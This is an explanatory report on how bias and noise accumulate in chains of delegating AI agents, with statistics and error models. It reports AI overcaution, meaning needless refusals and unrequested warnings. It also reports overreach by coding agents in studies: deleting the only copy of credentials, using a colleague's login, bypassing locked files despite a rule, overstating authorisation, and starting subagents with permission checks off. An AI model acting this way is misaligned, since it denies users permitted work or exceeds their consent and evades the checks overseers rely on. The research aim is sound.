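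Models can refuse far more often when a request involves biology. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless research prompts in 91.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%, although the test had only 12 such prompts. Newer models have replaced both. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal of any recent model, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra avoids such refusals better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters can still block a request that the model would answer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the underlying model rarely refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics, but the filters on Fable 5.1 block some harmless uses in cybersecurity.

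If every handoff had an independent 2.8% risk of refusal, 11% of four-layer chains would stop before finishing. At GPT-5.4's refusal rate on medical questions, 0.2% would. The sender has a good chance of noticing a refusal because it interrupts the work, while an unnecessary warning or a tighter limit is easier to miss because the work continues.

Unrequested warnings are also harder to count. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, asked three chatbots 21 health questions based on the worries of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. One of the researchers tagged the answers for habits such as recommending unnecessary visits to a doctor, and a second person checked ten of them. At least one of the two found needless advice to watch for symptoms in five of the ten, while neither found a refusal. A count of refusals would therefore have missed this kind of caution. But the two agreed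 on only one of those five, so the tags are too unreliable for estimating a bias per layer.

The most thorough comparison with people, *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026), concerns risk. It tested 54 models and kept the 29 that were competent and consistent enough to score. It compared these with 547 people on surveys, choices between a gamble and a guaranteed payment, and personal dilemmas such as whether to start a new career. The models were slightly more risk averse than the people and varied less.

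But the direction depended on the test. Most Claude models were relatively willing to take risks in the survey, which asks about activities such as skydiving, but relatively risk averse when choosing between gambles with large prizes. With prizes of $10, many models just calculated which option paid the most on average. A model's survey answers predicted how risky its advice on the dilemmas was, but its choices between gambles did not. An older study, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), also found no common direction. In its game of chance, GPT and Gemini models were more risk averse than people, while Claude, DeepSeek and OpenAI's o4-mini sought more risk.

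Fish and colleagues also checked whether models adapt their advice to the person asking. A model's survey score predicted how often it recommended the riskier option, but they detected no effect of the person's score. If the same is true in delegation, a bold owner and a cautious one would get similar plans from the same manager. The evidence that the person's score doesn't matter is weak, because its estimated effect was more than half as large as that of the model's score, though less certain.

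None of these tests passes the cautious answer to a second agent, so they can't show whether caution accumulates over handoffs. Whether a chain seems to add caution also depends on which property a researcher measures. A chain could add caution by shortening the owner's deadline and tightening the limit on payment code, but reduce it by stating the guess about the discount module as fact, because rewriting often removes hedges such as "probably".

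### Doing more than the user authorised

Coding agents also have the opposite habit of exceeding the request. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on harmless tasks that left room for unauthorised actions. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, some project files and the only copy of the access credentials for a live system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything, whereas a careful agent would have deleted the junk and asked about the rest.

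The researchers wrote two versions of each of 76 tasks, identical except that one included a paragraph on what the user had consented to. The table shows how often Claude Code took an unauthorised action with each of three models.

| Model | With the statement of consent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The study's most prominent result, the rise from 0.0% to 17.1%, comes from the Chinese model GLM-4.6 running inside Anthropic's software, not from a Claude model. The rise is also specific to these tasks. In the main set of 500 tasks, which varied several other features at random, the statement of consent made only a 2.6-point difference for GLM-4.6. Some of the recorded overreach was probably harmless, since a person who checked 50 runs agreed with only about three quarters of those the scoring program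 had flagged.

A manager that shortens its brief to a subagent could easily drop the statement of what the user allows, leaving the subagent to guess. The statement can be lost only once in a chain, but each additional layer may add another agent with the tools to exceed those limits.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, wanted more natural situations. They cut 100 real coding sessions at a suitable point and had a language model continue each one, playing the user and supplying the results of the agent's commands. They did this for three agents and three situations, with one run per case:

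- A colleague's login was available after the agent's own had failed. The agents used it in 1–6% of sessions.
- The user asked only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 changed files anyway in 31% of sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6%.
- A file that the agent needed to edit was locked. The agents tried to unlock it or get around the lock in 87–94% of sessions.

In one session, a user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen to handle errors a certain way. The model took the question as a complaint and edited three files. This is the reverse of the literalism that Anthropic's guide warns about, where Claude only suggests changes that the user wants it to make. However, the rates for "how" and "why" questions include some trivial edits. In the manually checked sample, three of ten cases were disputed because the agent had changed only comments or documentation.

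A locked file may look like a technical fault, so Lim and Neo repeated that test with an explicit rule against editing locked files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then completely stopped bypassing the lock, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of them, it acknowledged the rule and reasoned that it would have to "work around it".

Such tests deliberately create opportunities for overreach, so their rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found a few cases in which the model worked around controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, or started subagents with permission checks switched off. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. They still matter in a delegation chain, because a subagent that receives an overstated authorisation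 can exceed the user's wishes while following its own instructions exactly.

### Overreach that recurs on the same tasks

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks repeatedly in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, which makes it possible to separate persistent errors from random noise. They built 648 tasks that an agent could complete with the access it had, and added a tempting shortcut to each. For instance, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for background. Three of the 13 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Qwen models, overstepped in more than half of all runs. On tasks where one of these three overstepped at least once in four runs, it did so in 83–86% of runs on average.

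That figure needs a comparison, because selecting tasks with at least one overstep raises it automatically. Suppose Sonnet 4.6 had the same 57.1% chance of overstepping in every run, whatever the task. The share of tasks with at least one overstep in four runs would be

1 − (1 − 0.571)⁴ = 96.6%

and on those tasks it would overstep in 0.571/0.966, or 59%, of runs. The table compares this assumption with the results for four models.

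| Model | Runs with an overstep | Tasks with at least one: expected | Tasks with at least one: observed | Recurrence: expected | Recurrence: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.1% | 97% | 66% | 59% | 86% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 38.9% | 86% | 57% | 45% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.8% | 52% | 25% | 32% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9% | 11% | 7% | 26% | 44% |

All four models' oversteps were concentrated on fewer tasks than chance would predict. The features of a task therefore strongly influence whether a model oversteps, as they would if each task had its own persistent offset. If fresh noise were the main cause, the oversteps would be spread more evenly across tasks.

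Splitting the tasks into two groups gives a rough estimate of this influence. If Sonnet 4.6 has an 86% chance of overstepping in each run on 66% of tasks, and never oversteps on the others, differences between tasks account for about two thirds of the variance. The overall rate would then vary by 1.1 percentage points between sets of runs, which is what Cao and colleagues measured. If overstepping were equally likely on every task, the rate would vary by 1.9 points. Four sets of runs are too few for a precise test, but the agreement is encouraging.

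An offset that repeats across runs may not repeat across layers. The first agent might overstep in every run by using the manager's mailbox, while the next agent has no access to it. The experiment tested agents working alone, and the paper lists delegated subagents among the risks it doesn't measure. If every agent in a chain had the same opportunity to overstep, the oversteps would accumulate in proportion to the chain's depth, and rerunning the chain would mostly produce the same ones.

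### When caution and overreach cancel

Opposite errors cancel only if they act on the same scale. If one manager cuts a 10-day deadline by 10% and the next extends it by 11%, the deadline is back to about 10 days. If the owner wants a repair limited to four files, a cautious agent that limits it to two can offset one that would have allowed six.

A chain can narrow the goal it passes down and still take unauthorised actions. In the shop example, "make checkout fast" became "make the discount module faster", a smaller job than the owner had in mind. The coding agent could finish that job and then delete an old backup nobody had mentioned. In a single score for boldness, the two errors might cancel out, even though the checkout would still be slow and the backup would be gone.

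The office tasks that Xu and colleagues studied show this separation between words and actions. Unauthorised actions increased with each added level of supervisors, but limits were no more likely to weaken or disappear. A single model can also have both habits. Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of the harmless biology trials in *RefusalBench*, yet it overstepped when looking up data in 57.1% of the runs by Cao and colleagues.

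Caution at one layer might cause overreach at the next. A manager could lock the payment files as a precaution without explaining why, and its subagent might treat the lock as a fault and remove it, as the agents in the continuation audits usually did. Excessive safety margins could have a similar effect, since an agent with 5.9 days left instead of 10 has more reason to skip an approval that takes two days. Estimating the combined effect of such errors therefore requires knowing how one affects the other.

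### What sets the direction

An agent's role and the software around it strongly affect how often it exceeds the request. In tests by Qu and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, and in 27.7% inside Claude Code. A bias measured for Sonnet 4.6 therefore means little unless the software is also named. *SNARE*, a follow-up by Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), attributes 56% of the variation in overreach to the software, 21% to the model and the rest to particular combinations of the two. Its method steered the tests towards situations that had already led to overreach, so its overall rate of 19.5% isn't an estimate of normal behaviour.

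OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first study, but in the follow-up, OpenHands paired with the model GLM-5 had the highest rate, 57.2%. The models, tasks and scoring rules all changed between the two studies, so neither establishes that OpenHands is generally cautious or bold.

Dividing the work between a planner and an executor can reduce overreach, but it can also greatly reduce task completion. When Cao and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, oversteps fell from 61% to 8% of runs. But among the runs without an overstep, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. Two of the other three models showed the same pattern, equally or less strongly, while Llama 3.1 8B overstepped more often and completed the task less often. An agent that does very little can appear careful, so a low rate of overreach isn't by itself evidence of a cautious bias.

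The wording of a request can affect refusals as much as the software does. In *RefusalBench*, Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of all biology prompts in their original form and 86.7% under a different framing. Claude Opus 4.7 refused at least 94% under every framing. A manager that rewrites a task could therefore make one subagent refuse it while barely affecting another.

Training probably also contributes to the direction of the bias, but the evidence is mostly correlational. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The Qwen 3.5 models, for example, scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless questions. Developers can sometimes improve both, as OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. Training for long tasks may instead lead models to exceed the request. Lim and Neo note that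 Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, suspects such training is why the model acts on its own initiative when an instruction is unclear.

A new version of a model can be more biased than the last on one kind of request and less biased on another. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Sonnet 5 also took fewer risky actions on its own initiative. A team that upgraded its agents would need to measure both refusals and unauthorised actions again, because a change in one doesn't predict the change in the other.

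## What averaging, instructions and mixed models do to each kind of error

A developer can reduce the noise in a chain by running every handoff several times and averaging the results. Suppose *E* agents independently restate the same brief. Their random errors have a combined variance of *E*σ², and dividing the sum by *E* divides the variance by *E*², which leaves σ²/*E*. The bias stays at μ because every attempt contains it. For a chain that averages *E* attempts at every layer,

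mean-square error after *n* layers = *n*²μ² + *n*σ²/*E*

*n*\* = σ²/(*E*μ²)

With a bias of μ = 0.2σ and five attempts per layer, the crossover depth falls from 25 layers to 5.

| Layers | Bias | Noise, one attempt | Noise, five attempts | Total error, one attempt | Total error, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2σ | 1σ | 0.45σ | 1.02σ | 0.49σ |
| 5 | 1σ | 2.24σ | 1σ | 2.45σ | 1.41σ |
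| 25 | 5σ | 5σ | 2.24σ | 7.07σ | 5.48σ |
| 100 | 20σ | 10σ | 4.47σ | 22.4σ | 20.5σ |

Averaging makes the chain more accurate, even though bias overtakes noise sooner. With five attempts per layer, the typical total error reaches 3σ at about 13 layers instead of 7. But most of the remaining error is bias, which averaging doesn't reduce, so further attempts help little. At 25 layers, even an unlimited number of attempts per layer would cut the total error by only 29% compared with a single attempt.

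Hägele and colleagues confirmed the 1/*E* rule for single answers. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of graduate-level science questions, averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers, and compared ten groups of each size. The variance fell in proportion to 1/*E* and the bias didn't change. If 80% of a model's squared error were variance, averaging 32 answers would lower that share to 11%. Hägele and colleagues call averaging impractical for agents that act in the world, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again.

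Sentences can't be averaged like numbers, so an agent that receives five versions of the owner's limit on payment code has to pick one, for instance by majority vote. If each version independently has a 20% chance of weakening the limit, voting lowers the chance of a weakened result to 6%. But if each version has a 60% chance, voting raises it to 68%.

### Four agents at every step

Parks and Alharthi compared their chain of twelve agents with two designs that use a team of four agents at every step. In one, a judge combines the four proposals. In the other, the agents read each other's proposals, revise their own and vote. Averaging four independent errors halves the noise, so the chain's total error should be twice that of either team. The measured ratios were 1.77 with a judge and 1.69 with a vote.

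If the agents had all made the same errors, the ratio would have been 1. An extension of the model covers partly shared errors. With a correlation ρ between the agents' errors at a step, the variance of the average of *k* agents is

(σ²/*k*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

A ratio of 1.77 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 under this formula, although the paper gives an upper limit of 0.06. But the judge could also work out its own answer, and the voting agents could correct mistakes after seeing other proposals, so some of the improvement may come from checking, which the averaging formula doesn't cover.

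### When every attempt makes the same mistake

Averaging can remove very little of a model's error if most of that error repeats whenever the model is given the same task. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with questions that call for rough numerical estimates. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models and measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1. They then split each error into the model's overall bias, a deviation specific to the question, and a random remainder.

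For the typical model, the question-specific part made up 90.6% of the variance. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. It would have reduced the error by 74–79% if the answers to each question had been unbiased as well as independent. Under the correlation formula, 30 answers that share this much of their error are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones.

These models had at most 72 billion parameters and ran with reasoning switched off, so the percentages may not apply to stronger models. How much averaging helps also depends on the questions. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, averaging reduced one model's error by 21.7%.

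Discussion made the agents agree without making them much more accurate. After teams of five saw each other's answers and revised their own twice, the spread of answers shrank by 93%, but the variance of the question-specific error fell by only 0.9%. Together, averaging and discussion reduced the error by 2.1% and used fifteen times as much computation as a single answer. Agents that revised their answers alone gained at least as much as those that saw other answers.

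If all the attempts in a delegation chain share a persistent offset, the mean-square error is *n*²(μ² + τ²) + *n*σ²/*E*, so averaging reduces the noise term, *n*σ²/*E*, but not the error from the offset.

### Less randomness

Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, reduces noise with less computation than averaging. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One article was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After 100 translations into Thai and back, it described a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it.

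One experiment tested the effect of temperature by using Llama 3.1 8B to translate 30 news articles back and forth between English and French. At a temperature near zero, the articles lost a few facts in the first two round trips and then remained stable, while at a temperature of 1 they kept losing facts. A stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or change any detail also preserved more facts.

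In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, by contrast, always choosing the most likely word distorted certainty more, mostly by overstating it. The two results are compatible because they concern different errors. A random slip in a translation can destroy a fact that no later translation restores, so reducing randomness preserves more facts. But if the model's most likely wording is too certain, removing randomness makes the model overstate more consistently.

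Suppose a lower temperature halves the noise in each layer but raises a bias of 0.2σ per layer by 15%. After four layers, the typical total error falls from 2.15σ to 1.36σ. Beyond about 58 layers, the added bias outweighs the reduction in noise. The 15% is illustrative, but it shows why a setting that helps in today's short chains could increase error in much longer ones.

In teams that average their answers, temperature may have little effect on the team's error. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 for four models, the spread of answers more than quadrupled, but the error of a team of ten changed by about 1% at most.

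### Subtracting a known bias

If a manager always cuts deadlines by 10%, a program can restore each original deadline by dividing by 0.9. But the developer usually has to estimate the bias from test runs, and the correction repeats any error in that estimate at every layer.

With *m* independent test handoffs, the estimate of the bias per handoff has a standard error of σ/√*m*. After *n* layers, the remaining bias is typically *n*σ/√*m*, while the noise is σ√*n*. The two are equal when *n* = *m*, so a developer who bases the correction on 100 test handoffs can expect the remaining bias to match the noise at around 100 layers.

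A correction based on too few tests can increase the error. With μ = 0.2σ and 16 test handoffs, the standard error is 0.25σ, which is larger than the bias. On average, the correction improves the result only if the number of test handoffs exceeds the original crossover depth, which is 25 here.

Even a precise correction for average error leaves errors specific to each task. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a straight-line correction to a model's estimates on nine tenths of the questions and applied it to the rest. This removed the overall bias, and a team of 30 then had 4.3% less error than a single agent, compared with 1.5% less without the correction. The error specific to each question stayed almost the same, because the line moves two equal estimates by the same amount even if one is too high and the other too low.

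### Instructions that balance the errors

Subtracting four percentage points from "probably" is harder than correcting a deadline, so a developer might instead tell the model to keep each claim as certain as it received it. Suppose a model strengthens 30% of claims by one step and weakens 10% by one step, and the instruction changes both figures to 20%. The model still gets 40% of claims wrong, but the bias per layer falls from 0.2 steps to zero.

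| Layers | Typical error without the instruction | Typical error with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 steps | 0.63 steps |
| 4 | 1.44 | 1.26 |
| 25 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 20.9 | 6.3 |

At one layer, the instruction doesn't change the typical error, so a test that only counts wrong handoffs would show no benefit. Over many layers, balanced errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of depth, as in stochastic rounding, while the total from unbalanced errors grows almost in proportion to depth.

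The instruction tested in *From 'May' to 'Is'* nearly balanced the increases and decreases but still left about 40% of sentences altered. Whether such errors would cancel in a chain depends on whether they are independent from layer to layer. If the same 20% of claims gain a step at every layer and another 20% always lose one, the average bias is still zero, but the typical error after 25 layers is 15.8 steps, compared with 3.2 for independent errors. Cancellation in later layers also doesn't help someone who acts on a single brief.

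### Mixing models

If a chain uses two models equally often, its bias per layer is the average of theirs. If one model adds 4 points of certainty per layer and the other adds 1, the mixed chain adds 2.5, which is worse than using only the second model. Opposite biases can cancel, but they may not if the chain uses both models equally. Biases of +4 and −1 would average +1.5, which is larger in size than the second model's bias. They would cancel if the chain used the second model for four layers out of five.

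Averaging models can't cancel biases that point the same way. In the estimation study's main experiment, all 15 models had a positive average error. Averaging them didn't reduce the bias at all, though it would have reduced it by a factor of 3.87 if their biases had been independent. Across 4,928 combinations of models, a mixed team typically had 6.3% less error than the average of its members' single-model teams, but none was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model.

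Voting has a similar limit on questions with fixed answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting doesn't reveal which one.

Choosing models that fail in different ways helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, usually by a small margin. The largest reduction, 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, was on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. The diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100 on that test and left more questions without a majority.

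*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) examines mixed models in systems where agents build on each other's judgments. The agents made 70 decisions, such as who should get an organ transplant, each with three candidates who differed in age, gender and race. Every agent divided a probability of 100% among the three. The researchers measured how unequal this division was with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all candidates have the same probability. The table shows the coefficient relative to its value for each system's first agent.

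| System | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini only | 1.69 | 2.01 | 1.98 | 2.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 only | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Both models | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.44 |

The mixed system fell between the two uniform ones, as the average of two biases in the same direction would. But the Gini coefficient doesn't show the direction of a bias. It would rise even if one run favoured the youngest candidate and the next favoured the oldest, so the increase could include noise. In a separate analysis of chains built on DeepSeek-V3, the final choices tended to favour younger people, women and Black people, which indicates a direction. The example prompts that Li and colleagues publish include instructions for agents to consider age, race and gender, so ordinary tasks might produce less inequality.

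Giving the agents different professions or roles didn't stop the inequality from growing either. An agent assigned to review the earlier reasoning sometimes reduced the inequality, but it rose again at the next step. In one visa decision, the researchers added a sentence saying that young people often innovate. The first agent then strongly favoured the youngest applicant, and later agents treated its argument as further evidence. Averaging their answers would not have removed this preference, because they had all adopted it.

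Translation chains that mixed models had no clear advantage. Mohamed and colleagues chose between Llama and Mistral at random for each translation. In Thai, the texts lost facts more slowly than with Mistral alone but faster than with Llama alone. In French, the mixed chain did slightly worse than either model alone.

### Checking each handoff

A check that compares each brief with its source can reduce both bias and noise. Suppose it catches and reverses three quarters of both upward and downward changes. The bias falls to a quarter of its former size. The variance also falls to about a quarter, so the standard deviation falls only to about half. With μ = 0.2σ, the crossover moves from 25 layers to about 103. Checking and averaging both reduce the total error, but checking delays the crossover and averaging brings it forward.

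A check that catches errors in one direction more often than the other can create a bias. For example, the early judge in *From 'May' to 'Is'* missed 9% of strengthened claims but only 1% of weakened ones. If a chain strengthened 20% of claims and weakened 20%, such a check would leave 1.8% strengthened and 0.2% weakened. Errors would be much rarer, but most of those left would be strengthened claims.

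Checks may also work worst on text that has been fully rewritten, as a new brief usually has. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed one commitment in each of 80 passages, for example from "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent". A model then reworded the rest of the passage but kept the altered sentence word for word. Four judge models saw the original and judged whether each altered version preserved its meaning. The table shows how often they wrongly approved an altered version.

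| Judge | Only the altered words differ | Rest of the passage also reworded | Reworded, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

In passages that a judge assessed in both forms, rewording raised false approvals by 23.3 to 60 percentage points, depending on the judge. No judge approved the small edit but rejected the reworded passage. In one case, DeepSeek identified the change from "often" to "always" but called it "minor" and approved the text. Giving judges the checklist, which covered qualifications, negation, frequency, scope and similar features, reduced false approvals by 24 to 76 points.

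A review of 24 reworded passages found possible further changes of meaning in 20, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of new wording around an identical claim. Any such changes gave the judges more reasons to reject the text, which makes their approvals more worrying. The checklist may also cause false alarms. With it, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only a heading had changed, and Kaliutau didn't test the checklist on faithful paraphrases of whole passages.

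### Passing on the original words

An agent that copies a sentence into the next brief adds no deviation to it. If every agent receives the owner's exact words, the only deviation comes from the last agent's interpretation. The mean-square error for the copied part is then μ² + σ² at any depth. With μ = 0.2σ, the typical error after 25 layers is 1.02σ instead of 7.07σ.

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of restoring the full requirement to damaged handoffs. They gave each of 64 damaged handoffs to two agents. With the damaged text, the agents recognised the requirement in 6.2% of cases and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. After the researchers restored the complete statement, including who could give approval and what to do without it, recognition rose to 99.2% and no agent chose a forbidden action. Telling the agents to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6%,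 but 95.3% of the handoffs remained damaged and could still mislead a later reader.

Managers may not copy details without being told to. In *AppSci-Bench*, managers sometimes left required field names out of their briefs. The guidance asked for clear descriptions and relevant context but not for exact copying. Better instructions may not be enough, though. Liu found that instructing the agents writing the notes didn't remove the loss between agents, but giving each new agent the complete record did.

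Software can pass on the original without relying on a model to retype it. *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents JAZ, which stores the user's prompt and the record of earlier work as variables that an agent can pass to a subagent by name. On 207 tasks that required information from much earlier in a simulated student's year, GPT-5.4 nano scored 73% with JAZ and 39% with a version that had subagents but no such variables. The test mainly measured memory for past events, so it is only indirect evidence that instructions would keep their meaning.

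Copying can't fully replace briefing, because each agent needs to know its own part of the job. In the online shop, "ask before changing payment code" can reach the coding agent unchanged, but the debugging agent still has to write the instruction to repair the discount module, since the owner didn't know what was wrong. If the owner's message is attached to that instruction, the coding agent can see that the discount module was only the probable cause and that the goal was a fast checkout.
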